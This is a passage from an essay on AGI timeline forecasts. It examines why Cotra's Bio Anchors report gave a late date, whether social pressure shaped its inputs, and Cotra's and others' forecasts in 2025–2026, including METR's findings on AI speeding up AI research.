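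How much this changed the date is less clear. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* credits it with much of the recent speed-up and cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there accepted that longer reasoning had given developers about two years of progress at almost no cost, but thought that longer reasoning would soon cost more than hiring people and that reinforcement learning was at least a thousand times less efficient than ordinary training.

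Measurements from 2025 suggest that AI progress accelerated, but not abruptly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the length of tasks that AI models could complete had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over two years, doubling every 210 days gives an 11-fold gain, while doubling every 135 days gives a 42-fold gain. Greenblatt found no very large jumps in 2025, despite big increases in reinforcement learning and what had seemed reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress.

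By late 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic suggested that AI's own help with research was a further cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributed some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which had let the same research effort produce more progress. So reasoning models changed how developers use computation and may have brought AGI a few years closer. But they are unlikely to explain most of a twenty-year error, because Cotra's rate was already too slow for ordinary training.

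### Whether an acceptable date came first

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, doubted that one bad input was the real cause of the late date. Ngo suggested that social pressure and the mood of the time had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used the correct rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. Ngo attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to deception, and did not know which explanation was closer to the truth.

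Ngo's evidence was that Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on the risk of catastrophe, had both later revised their estimates in the direction opinion was moving. Cotra had attributed her 2022 revision mostly to thinking and conversation, so Ngo saw no clear reason for it to move the same way as opinion. Ngo acknowledged that this evidence was open to doubt because both revisions came before ChatGPT's release, when opinion shifted most.

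Alexander had taken this possibility seriously since 2022, but said that re-examining the report had made him believe it less. Cotra had found only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom in choosing the input that turned out to be wrong. He thought the other inputs were more or less right. She had adjusted the rate towards slower progress, but he thought the date would have been far too late even if she had adjusted it towards faster progress.

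Ngo replied that Cotra's 2022 post listed about five changes that made the date earlier, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Reasonable versions of the model could therefore give earlier dates, so the date depended partly on the modeler's choices.

A calculation with the 2020 inputs supports Ngo on this point. With Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the unadjusted 16-month halving time and no limit on algorithmic gains, a developer can afford the median requirement in about 2032. But Cotra had as much room to choose inputs that gave a later date, since her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090. Her freedom to choose inputs therefore makes Ngo's explanation possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

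One reader admitted that the report had shortened their timelines considerably, but that if Cotra had used the true rate of algorithmic progress, they would not have believed it and would have trusted the whole report less. The prospect of such reactions might have pressured Cotra to conform. But her forecast of a billion-dollar training run is evidence that she was not mainly trying to avoid surprising people, because it was far above what the median superforecaster expected even two years later.

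A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* suggested that institutional pressure could have acted through the choice of author, without Cotra adjusting anything. The commenter wrote that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report and will somehow give the job to a sincere person whose conclusion does not shock it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Later revisions are poor evidence of whether a forecaster follows the data or the crowd. Rapid AI progress also shifts general opinion, so both kinds of forecaster will move their dates earlier.

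Dated copies of Cotra's spreadsheet would be more useful. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, five months before she published. Ngo's explanation would be far less convincing if the copies showed that Cotra fixed the inputs before she saw the resulting date and then left them alone. It would be much more convincing if an early version gave 2035 and she then changed several inputs, without new evidence, in ways that made the date later.

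Researchers could also ask people to estimate each input without telling them how the model uses it. The 2022 forecasting tournament came close to this. Superforecasters answered questions on three of the inputs separately, and their answers gave a median of about 2090 in Cotra's model. Outsiders with no stake in Open Philanthropy's approval therefore gave answers that implied an even later date, which is evidence against pressure from the funder in particular. It is weaker evidence against the influence of the general mood, which the superforecasters may have shared. Testing whether the funder had picked a congenial author would require knowing who else it considered and what they believed.

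The swings in AI timelines during 2025 and 2026 offer another test. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models, went out of fashion in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026. Throughout, AI kept getting a bit more useful every month. A forecaster who followed the measurements should therefore have moved fairly steadily, while one who followed opinion should have reversed twice. Kokotajlo's group did move later and then earlier again, but gave measurements as its reason, so even these swings do not clearly show whether forecasters were following measurements or opinion.

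### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra had joined METR by 2026. In January she predicted the length of the software tasks that the best model at the end of the year would complete half the time. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

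By early March, Cotra's January forecasts for software engineering already seemed to her much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that the figure for the best measured model had risen from about five hours to about twelve, though the estimate was so noisy that anything from 5.3 to 66 hours was plausible. She had again erred in the late direction, and a habit of choosing respectable numbers would help explain why. But she had set her median above the trend, so the January forecast is weak evidence of such a habit.

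A commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported that in a *New York Times* discussion a few weeks before Alexander's essay, Cotra had called AGI very likely within ten years but expected limited effects by 2030. In November she discussed METR's findings about Anthropic, though she had not worked on them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

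That is an extrapolation rather than a new median, and it depends on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. Davidson now expected AI to automate its own research sooner than he had before, but still thought a shortage of computation for experiments might slow progress afterwards.
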